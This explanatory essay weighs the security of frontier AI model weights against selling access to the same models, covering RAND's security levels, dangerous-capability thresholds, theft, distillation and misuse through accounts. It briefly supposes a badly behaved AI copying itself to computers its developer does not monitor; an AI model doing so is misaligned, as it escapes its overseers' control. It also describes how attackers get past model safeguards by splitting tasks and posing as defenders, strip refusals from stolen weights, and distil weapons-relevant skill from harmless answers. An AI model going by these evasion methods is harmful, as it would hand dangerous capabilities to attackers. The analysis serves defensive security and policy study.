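# Public access to AI models with dangerous capabilities, and the security of their weights

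## What does it mean to treat access to a model as part of its security?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. Most customers never hold a copy of the model. They send it tasks over the internet and get answers back. The companies also try to stop thieves, including foreign intelligence services, from copying the models. Selling access and preventing theft rarely conflicted when models could do little serious harm. The strongest models can now find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write the code that exploits them, and developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A customer who wants such abilities for an attack may be able to get them through ordinary access, without stealing the model.

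Treating access to a model as part of its security means counting a customer who can use its dangerous capabilities as a security problem, alongside a thief who steals its weights. On this view, security requires restricting who can use those capabilities, and protecting the weights is only part of that.

### Weights and the API

A model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model answers well, and the finished weights hold what it has learned. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a thief would target the weights first because they condense the training data, computing time and engineering into one digital object. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running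 a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together. RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret, and thought a thief might work it out from the weights.

Customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to computers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider. Those computers hold the weights in memory, use them to compute each reply, and send back the reply but not the weights. A chat website works the same way. The weights are also far too large to leak unnoticed in an ordinary exchange, since a reply is usually a few kilobytes of text and the weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the current state of the art) run to terabytes.

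The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. As RAND observed, securing particular copies is then pointless. A developer may also let another organisation run a model on that organisation's premises.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer must guard its weights depends on who is trying to take them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into a single operation. It catalogued 38 ways to gain access to weights, including phishing, bribery, tapping cables and armed break-ins. It then judged which of these each class could use and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

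| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with small means but good access |
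| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The specialists in the last row have skills years ahead of anything publicly known, and the state supporting them can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them. A later RAND report on protecting the research know-how behind AI models reprints these classes unchanged.

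RAND describes a system at SL5, its top level, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it held that nobody could yet build one. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore better read as informed targets than as tested standards.

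RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND considered the misuse of legitimate APIs important but outside its scope, so a developer could meet SL5 in full and still have a customer who uses the model to write attack software. The scale does include some controls on access, because an attacker can work towards a copy of the model through the interface. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants developers to limit how many requests a customer can make with one set of credentials, and to watch for and block requests that look malicious.

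### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

RAND took no position on which models need which security level. Developers have tried to settle that by naming in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this principle "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a given level of ability, then stricter measures should follow, for example against misuse and the theft of weights.

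OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for cybersecurity. A model counts as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. "Critical" is the upper threshold, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

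- Equipped with tools and with no human intervening, the model can build working zero-day exploits, of every degree of severity, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day is a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed, and an exploit is code that turns a flaw into a way in.
- The model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only the goal.

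Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The text may also change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The two conditions were still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI says Astra found and combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser, so that opening a single HTML file let the model's code run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

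Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The summary lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as having likely crossed this threshold.

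CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic revised its wording in version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, to match the threat it had in mind more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording is about whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification and not a change of substance, but replacing the world's best specialists appears harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

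CB-1 concerns how many people could build a weapon at all, while CB-2 concerns the new kinds of weapon that a capable few could build. OpenAI draws a similar line in biology and chemistry. Its "High" level covers help that lets novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level covers help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the work itself with laboratory equipment.

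### Stopping theft and limiting use

Once a model passes a threshold, its developer needs two quite different kinds of protection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes "security mitigations", which prevent bad actors from stealing a model, and "deployment mitigations", which keep them from reaching its dangerous abilities through the intended API.

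The measures against theft are mostly familiar from other kinds of computer security. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that developers encrypt weights in storage and in transit, grant access by role, and keep the weights on secure servers and off local devices. Shah and colleagues add a measure specific to AI work. They recommend reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own, so that researchers do their daily work through an interface that the developer can harden. The higher levels of RAND's scale include physical measures, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system.

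Safeguards, by contrast, limit what people get from a running model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. It can monitor accounts, ban users, or restrict a model to people it has vetted. Shah and colleagues report that removing the dangerous ability altogether has so far proved technically elusive and may damage useful abilities too.

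Neither kind of measure can replace the other. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model, because the developer's own computers run the weights for that customer. A classifier is a separate program that stays on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without it. The model's trained refusals are part of the stolen weights, but the thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. RAND accordingly describes the thief's ability to abuse a stolen model as nearly unrestrained.

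### One capability, three channels

An adversary can gain a dangerous ability from a model through three access channels: theft of the model's weights, use through an account, and distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model acquires some of its abilities. To see how these channels differ, suppose that an adversary wants to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a widely used program.

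With stolen weights, the adversary runs the model on its own machines and uses it on the program's code. It can run as many copies as its chips allow, against any number of targets, for as long as it likes. Nobody else sees the requests. The developer cannot withdraw the stolen copy and may never learn that it exists.

An adversary with an account tries to do the same work using the model on the developer's computers. Each request has to get past the model's refusals and any classifiers the developer runs, which the adversary might manage by posing as a security tester or breaking the task into harmless-looking pieces. The developer keeps a record and can close the account, but it cannot take back an answer. If the model has already produced a working exploit, the adversary can keep using it without the model until someone repairs the flaw.

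Distillation also starts from an account, but the adversary uses it to collect a large number of answers, such as worked examples of how the model reads code and spots a weakness, and trains its own model on them. If this succeeded, the adversary would keep the ability even without the account, and the developer's safeguards would no longer apply. It is unclear how much of the skill the new model would acquire. RAND lists distillation among the attacks that developers should guard against, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

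An adversary could also, in principle, use an account to obtain an exploit from a model and then use that exploit to steal the model's weights. RAND lists exploiting a zero-day as one way to get at weights, and OpenAI names its own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might help someone hack.

### Who the adversaries are

RAND's classes measure an attacker's means. What the attacker wants matters just as much for the choice of channel.

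A lone criminal belongs in one of the two lowest classes of attacker, with at most a few weeks and $10,000 to spend. Such a person is unlikely to succeed in stealing weights from a well-defended company and has little reason to try, because an account is cheap and one working exploit from the model may be enough for the crime.

Organised groups, such as cybercrime syndicates and well-funded terrorist organisations, can spend up to $1 million and several months. They can run many accounts under different names, keep trying after a ban, and look for help inside the company. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as the syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

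A rival developer wants the model's general ability for its own product, so a single exploit is of little use to it. Distillation suits it well because it already has the chips and engineers to train a model. The developer may not intend an attack, but the danger comes if the copied ability ends up in a model with weaker safeguards or in one whose weights anyone can download.

States can use every channel, and RAND estimates that the most capable of them can mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind each year. RAND also expects capable actors to hold several zero-days, or unreported flaws, at any given time. A model that finds zero-days therefore adds to what a major intelligence agency already has, while it might give a lone criminal his first. A state may still badly want the weights, because they would let it do more work and keep that work secret. Nothing prevents its officers from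 opening an account like anyone else, or from backing a company that does. A developer looking at a stream of requests will often be unable to tell which of these adversaries sent it.

A developer can guard a model like a state secret and still sell access to it by subscription. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers of security, and a network for the weights with no connection to the outside world. RAND made an exception to that isolation for production use, and called for more research into how a developer could serve customers at SL5. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI, without waiting for that research, was preparing a broad release of Astra on the day it placed the model at its Critical level, with the most advanced cybersecurity features going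 only to a small group of testers.

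## Is it inconsistent to guard weights against states while selling access to the model?

Critics who think such a developer contradicts itself can put their case in three lines:

1. Developers guard a model's weights because its capability is dangerous in an adversary's hands.
2. An adversary can get that capability through an account.
3. So guarding the weights achieves little.

In January 2026 a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News told luiscosio, a developer who works on SL5 protection for AI companies, that the effort was an unwinnable game because attackers "always have indirect access through inference of the model", meaning they can run the model to get answers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked what the point of protecting weights would be "if you can just distill the model", then argued that protecting them still has a point.

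Even if both premises are true, a developer could remove the inconsistency either by guarding the weights less closely or by selling access less freely. The commenter concluded that locking down weights was futile. luiscosio replied that some SL5 work no longer assumes unrestricted use through an API. He and his colleagues were prototyping gateways that connect a model to its users only through a narrow, monitored channel, such as a serial or optical link, though he didn't think this was practical for today's models.

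### Why developers guard weights

Developers do cite danger as a reason for guarding weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of protections for models above one of its capability thresholds. In a 2025 report on ASL-3, the company said it aimed to prevent misuse both by making these models harder to use for catastrophic harm and by protecting their weights from theft, so it did not rely on weight security alone.

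A developer would have reasons to guard its weights even if the model had no dangerous capabilities. Weights are expensive property, and Brundage expects some to cost billions of dollars to train. Governments also care about the commercial and strategic lead. When American agencies warned of distillation by Chinese companies in September 2026, the acting director of the cybersecurity agency CISA complained that distillation threatened to close the gap with American developers.

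The forum post *Hot Take* uses the commercial reason as an objection to weight security. It argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, whereas perfect security would let the first company or country to build a very powerful AI dominate the rest. Better security might therefore encourage a race. The post acknowledges that it leaves out misuse, and that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it.

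### What an adversary can get through an account

Adversaries, including states, do get dangerous help through accounts. Just Security, a national security publication, describes a campaign in which a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got past the model's safety features by splitting the work into separate tasks and presenting them as repairs to security flaws, and it broke into a handful of its targets.

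Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, these include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits.

Refusing to sell a model in a country doesn't stop companies there from using it. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that AI companies there bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI described the same trade in a joint warning.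 The resellers hide which country a request comes from, and the operators of the distillation campaigns strip out identifying information. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

None of these cases shows an adversary getting everything from an account that it would have got from the weights. The state-sponsored group had to disguise its work, and Anthropic found out. An adversary can get some dangerous help through an account, but the conclusion about weights requires a stronger premise, that an account is nearly as useful to the adversary as a stolen copy, and this is much more doubtful.

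### What a developer keeps when it sells access

A developer that sells access can go on intervening, but it loses nearly all of that control over a stolen copy.

A model's safeguards stay in place when its developer sells access to it, but a thief who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, said in a February 2024 talk that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Retraining a much larger model would cost more, but presumably far less than training one from scratch. Some researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. *Preventing AI Misuse* describes methods that make a model accurate only for someone who holds a cryptographic key, though each method has different trade-offs.

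Logs let the developer see what users are doing. Anthropic detected a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Logs are harder to use when an adversary spreads its work over many accounts, but they still show patterns. The American agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts with synchronized activity.

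A developer that spots an abuser can close the account and repair the safeguard the abuser got past, which protects the model against the same method from every other customer. The agencies also suggest covert measures, such as sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. These measures can affect honest users. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after it emerged that its new model, Fable 5, had been secretly giving limited answers to people suspected of trying to replicate its technology.

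Developers can also limit how much each account uses the model. Someone who steals the weights avoids that limit but needs chips to run the model, and those may be scarce. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, but an adversary short of chips could still get more work done through many accounts, which use the developer's chips, than with a stolen copy.

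Finally, a developer that sells access to a model can later withdraw it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, a limited version of Mythos, was widely available, while few customers could use Mythos itself. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Doing so would not have disabled a stolen copy. The forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* similarly argues that publishing a model's weights removes many of the controls otherwise available after release.

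Switching a model off also takes it away from defenders. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order. They argued that the Mythos models were not unique in being good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of the models while adversaries were advancing quickly.

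### Why steal a model that is on sale?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists several purposes that stolen weights serve and an account doesn't. A thief can use the model without safeguards for surveillance or weapons work, or sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million. An activist might publish them on principle. Banerjee also counts the model as a possible thief, since a badly behaved AI might copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't monitor.

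Banerjee thinks that stealing a model before its release could be especially valuable if the model speeds up AI research. He imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it and speed up its own research in the same way, but could not buy access to it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, describes other models that companies keep for their own staff, including versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to behave dangerously for research. A company that secures its weights protects all of these models as well as the product it sells.

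A stolen copy can also help an adversary attack the public service. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on the security research blog cleverhans, distinguishes thieves who want to stop paying for a model from those who want a copy for reconnaissance before another attack. An adversary with its own copy can test thousands of ways to get past the model's refusals without alerting anyone, then use the best ones against the public service.

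Banerjee also explains why stealing weights may bring little profit. A state without large data centres couldn't undercut the original developer's prices. A thief would learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model. And if open-weight models are only a few months behind, a buyer has less reason to pay for stolen ones. These points weaken the commercial motive for theft, but they matter much less to a state that wants to use a model in secret, without safeguards.

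### When the charge succeeds

The charge of inconsistency is strongest when the developer's safeguards fail against the adversary in question, when a few answers are enough to do the harm, or when training another model on the answers gives it most of the original model's ability.

Safeguards may well fail against states. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that high robustness against misuse by state-level actors would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve on its own. An adversary may also get round restrictions on who can use a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day Anthropic launched its limited-release programme. If a developer cannot stop a state from misusing its model through an account, guarding the weights does not keep the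 capability from that state, though it does keep the state from having a permanent, private copy.

Monitoring is more likely to catch an adversary who needs many answers than one who needs few. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 3% chance of noticing each harmful request and closes the account as soon as it notices one. Someone who needs 100 answers then has a 95% chance of being caught before finishing, compared with 14% for someone who needs five. This assumes that each request carries an independent risk of detection and that the ban holds. An adversary who has a reliable disguise or a hundred other accounts ready will do much better.

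A beginner who needs help at every stage of making a weapon would have to ask many questions, but an expert hacker who needs one working exploit might ask very few. A more capable model could also do more of the work in a single answer, so logs and bans offer less protection as models improve, unless the developer can check answers before sending them.

If an adversary can copy most of a model's ability by training on its answers, it ends up with something close to a stolen copy. But the transfer may be incomplete. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the model remains a black box to whoever distils it, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that an API doesn't expose the information needed for knowledge distillation in the full technical sense. Brundage expects that in some cases an attacker will still want the actual weights.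 The next section covers how far dangerous abilities transfer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a developer gains by guarding its weights depends on the other channels. The numbers here are invented to show how this works, and nobody has measured the real ones. Take one adversary. For each channel, multiply the probability that the adversary succeeds by the severity of the harm that would follow, counting the harm from a stolen copy as 1.0. The expected harm is the sum over the channels:

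expected harm = (probability × severity for theft) + (the same for distillation) + (the same for use through an account)

| Situation | Theft | Distillation | Use through an account | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards work | 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.30 | 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Safeguards work, theft 10 times less likely | 0.03 × 1.0 = 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
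| Safeguards work, theft 100 times less likely | 0.003 × 1.0 = 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.333 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.35 |
| Safeguards fail, theft 10 times less likely | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.08 |

With working safeguards, making theft ten times less likely removes 43% of the expected harm. Another tenfold reduction in the likelihood of theft removes only 7.5% of the remaining harm, because nearly all of it comes through the other two channels. At that point, a developer would do better to spend its next dollar on safeguards or on detecting distillation.

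In this simple sum, the first cut in theft lowers the total harm by 0.27 whether the safeguards hold or fail, so guarding the weights is worth just as much in both cases. If the safeguards fail, that reduction is only 20% of the total because the total is larger, so the low percentage doesn't support the charge of inconsistency.

The sum is too simple because it treats the harm from account access and the harm from stolen weights as separate. An adversary who can already do most of the damage through an account gains little by also stealing the weights. Counting the overlapping harm twice brings the total to 1.35, which is more than the harm from a theft that was certain to succeed.

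Suppose instead that the adversary does only the worst harm it can, and that its chances of success on each channel are independent. Guarding the weights then prevents only the harm that theft would add to what the adversary could do through the other channels. With working safeguards, distillation and account use together give an expected harm of 0.276, so cutting the chance of theft from 0.30 to 0.03 reduces expected harm by 0.27 × (1 − 0.276), or about 0.20. When the safeguards fail, expected harm from the other channels is 0.834, and the same cut reduces expected harm by 0.27 × (1 − 0.834), or about 0.04. So once the calculation includes overlap, failed safeguards do take away most of the value of guarding the weights against this adversary.

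The chances are not really independent either. An adversary might use an exploit obtained through an account to steal the weights, or use stolen weights to practise getting past the safeguards. Protecting one channel better could therefore reduce the danger from another.

### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

The example assumed that a developer could make theft ten times less likely. That seems plausible against an ordinary criminal gang, but people disagree about whether anyone could do it against a leading state.

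Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their reasons seriously. An attacker needs only one way in, and a developer depends on chips, software and staff from many places. States will also spend heavily on attacks. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Ladish points out that Chinese hackers stole many of the F-35 fighter's designs by first breaking into less secure contractors, although the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs.

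Pessimists also point to the cost. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought a company that spent this much when its competitors didn't would fall behind, so commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not SL5. Anthropic cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level actors will need help from the national security community, according to an outside summary of its February 2026 announcement.

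The companies' progress so far gives the pessimists some support. In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at level three or just below it and had found their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers. The comparison is rough, because the first is a personal guess and the second is a newspaper's account of reviews. The companies have also made some improvements. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run, and that it limits how fast data can leave its network, though not yet in hardware as SL4 requires.

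Ladish is nonetheless optimistic about the engineering. He called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it requires no new fundamental science. Phones already contain separate security chips that stay protected when the rest of the phone is compromised, and he thinks engineers could build something similar for weights. He repeated RAND's estimate that the necessary research might take up to five years.

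Brundage is optimistic because almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, including most of the developer's own researchers. A developer could therefore keep them in something like a vault and let only questions and answers pass in and out. He compares this with the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people rely on those keys every day, and the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a key is tiny and does one fixed job, while a frontier model runs on a great many chips under software that changes constantly. Brundage also says that the hardware features many experts would want for this purpose don't yet work for full-size models.

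The size of the weights helps the defender. If a developer could hold hidden outflow to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to remove a two-terabyte model. But a popular service also sends out a lot of legitimate data. At four kilobytes an answer, 500 million answers come to two terabytes, the size of the whole model in this example. A developer with that much traffic cannot rely on a low cap on total outflow, so it has to tell real answers from disguised pieces of the weights. Selling access widely can therefore make theft harder to prevent, a drawback that is not part of the inconsistency charge.

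The two sides also disagree partly because they have different goals. Brundage gives up on protecting most research secrets, which employees can carry away in their heads, and wants the highest security only for the weights of some models. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one, but doesn't ask for a system that no state could ever break. Even this is a demanding target, since he expected training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet did.

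## How much of a dangerous capability can be copied from a model's answers?

A model can gain part of a dangerous ability by training on another model's harmless-looking answers. In an experiment published in January 2026, researchers trained an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers about harmless chemistry. The training closed about 39% of the gap between the two models on chemical-weapons tasks. Chinese AI companies have collected answers from American models on a far larger scale, but how much ability they gained from them is unknown and disputed.

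Most safeguards judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous in itself. A developer that relies on them could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still give answers that others could use to train a model that won't refuse.

### What an adversary collects

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on the answers of another, called the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often.

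Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text, known as the chain of thought or protected reasoning, and show customers a summary. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the hidden text can reveal how a model breaks down a problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers it the most valuable material a distiller can get. How much a student model can learn therefore depends on whether the distiller gets the hidden reasoning as well as the ordinary answers.

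### Harmless chemistry and chemical weapons

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability one model can gain by training on another's ordinary answers. The student models were four open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, altered so that they never refuse. They would help with a chemical weapon but lacked the knowledge to do it well. The main teacher model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had more of this knowledge but also had safeguards. The researchers trained the students on the teacher's answers about harmless chemistry, after filtering out chemicals that looked useful for weapons. They then tested the students on eight chemical-weapons tasks, on topics such as synthesis, purification and larger-scale production.

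For comparison, the researchers got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and had it do the same tasks. They reported the share of the gap that training closed:

share of gap closed = (student's score after training − student's score before) ÷ (teacher's score − student's score before)

If a student scored 1 before training and 1.8 afterwards, and the teacher scored 3, training closed 40% of the gap. The main results were these:

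| Student | Training data | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student | The same | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless chemistry answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chemical-weapons answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers on organic synthesis, collected in a similar way to the weapons answers | 33.7% |
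| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers on inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |

Training on chemistry textbooks or on the student's own answers helped little or made the student worse, so most of the gain came from the teacher. The teacher's safeguards limited that gain. Llama closed 50.9% of the gap when trained on weapons answers and 33.7% when trained on harmless ones, so withholding the weapons answers removed about a third of the benefit. An adversary could still get the other two-thirds from harmless answers, which there was no reason to block.

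Even when Claude 4 Opus was the teacher, the researchers measured the student's gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student therefore came most of the way to a model of the previous generation, and presumably remained further behind its own teacher. But its large improvement depended on having a better teacher. Releasing a stronger model may therefore make existing open-weight models more dangerous in the hands of anyone willing to train them. Kaunismaa and colleagues add that if a frontier model goes far past a dangerous-capability threshold, a copy could cross the same threshold while still well behind the original.

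The researchers also tested a version of Claude behind strict classifiers, which refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions. With a different set of harmless questions, they collected enough answers to close 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unprotected model. The classifiers gave almost no protection against this kind of copying, even though they blocked many legitimate chemistry questions.

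The benefit fell quickly as the harmless subject became less related to the dangerous one, and inorganic chemistry helped much less than organic chemistry. A developer might therefore stop most of the transfer by restricting the model's help with a fairly narrow range of ordinary science, though chemists who work in that range would lose that help too.

The scores are for written instructions, not laboratory results. An AI model graded the instructions, and in a check on pairs of answers it agreed with human chemical-weapons experts 88% of the time. But it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, and a single wrong solvent can ruin a synthesis. A student model that closes 39% of the gap may still be unable to write instructions that work. The models in the experiment were several generations old by the end of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

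### Programming and cyberattacks

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested only chemistry. The closest harmless subject to cyberattacks is ordinary programming, which a developer can hardly restrict because it is much of what customers pay for. In November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also help an attacker.

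OpenAI studied this internally by training versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. One version was trained on what customers normally see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. The other was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning.

After the first round of training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact reasoning then led only at the largest amount of computing power tested. At smaller amounts, the student trained on ordinary outputs did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI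 Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* likewise reports that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets. Neither article gives the students' scores, so readers cannot tell from them how much cyber ability either student gained.

OpenAI took the results to suggest that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack ability. That may be true against an adversary with the money to run a model at the highest budget, but the results give little reason to think that hiding the reasoning helps against one with less computing power.

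OpenAI also measured only how much the exact reasoning added beyond training on ordinary outputs. That is a narrower question than the one that matters most for access, which is how much of a dangerous capability can be copied in total. A small difference between the students could mean that neither learned much about attacks, or that ordinary outputs were enough for both to learn most of what the teacher could teach.

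Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about hiding the reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that when a student model is later trained with reinforcement learning, data that customers can easily get from current APIs improves its reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do. They studied general reasoning, not attack skills. But like OpenAI's result, theirs shows that a defence that looks effective straight after distillation may lose much of its value once the adversary trains the student further, as a serious adversary probably would.

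### How well developers can hide the reasoning

Developers have put much of their recent effort into protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could help solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

OpenAI has since reported a large improvement in its own automated tests. Attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI used six attacking models that adapted to its system's responses, which makes the test harder than a fixed list of attacks. Still, OpenAI chose the attackers and did the scoring, and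 a determined human team may find methods that those models missed.

Anthropic reported a similar improvement on 12 October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The widely reported fall of 90% to 99% comes from this estimate. Unlike OpenAI's test, the estimate is based on the behaviour of real attackers, but it covers only what they took from Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek points out that the figure has had no independent audit and doesn't show that the attackers gave up or stayed away from other providers.

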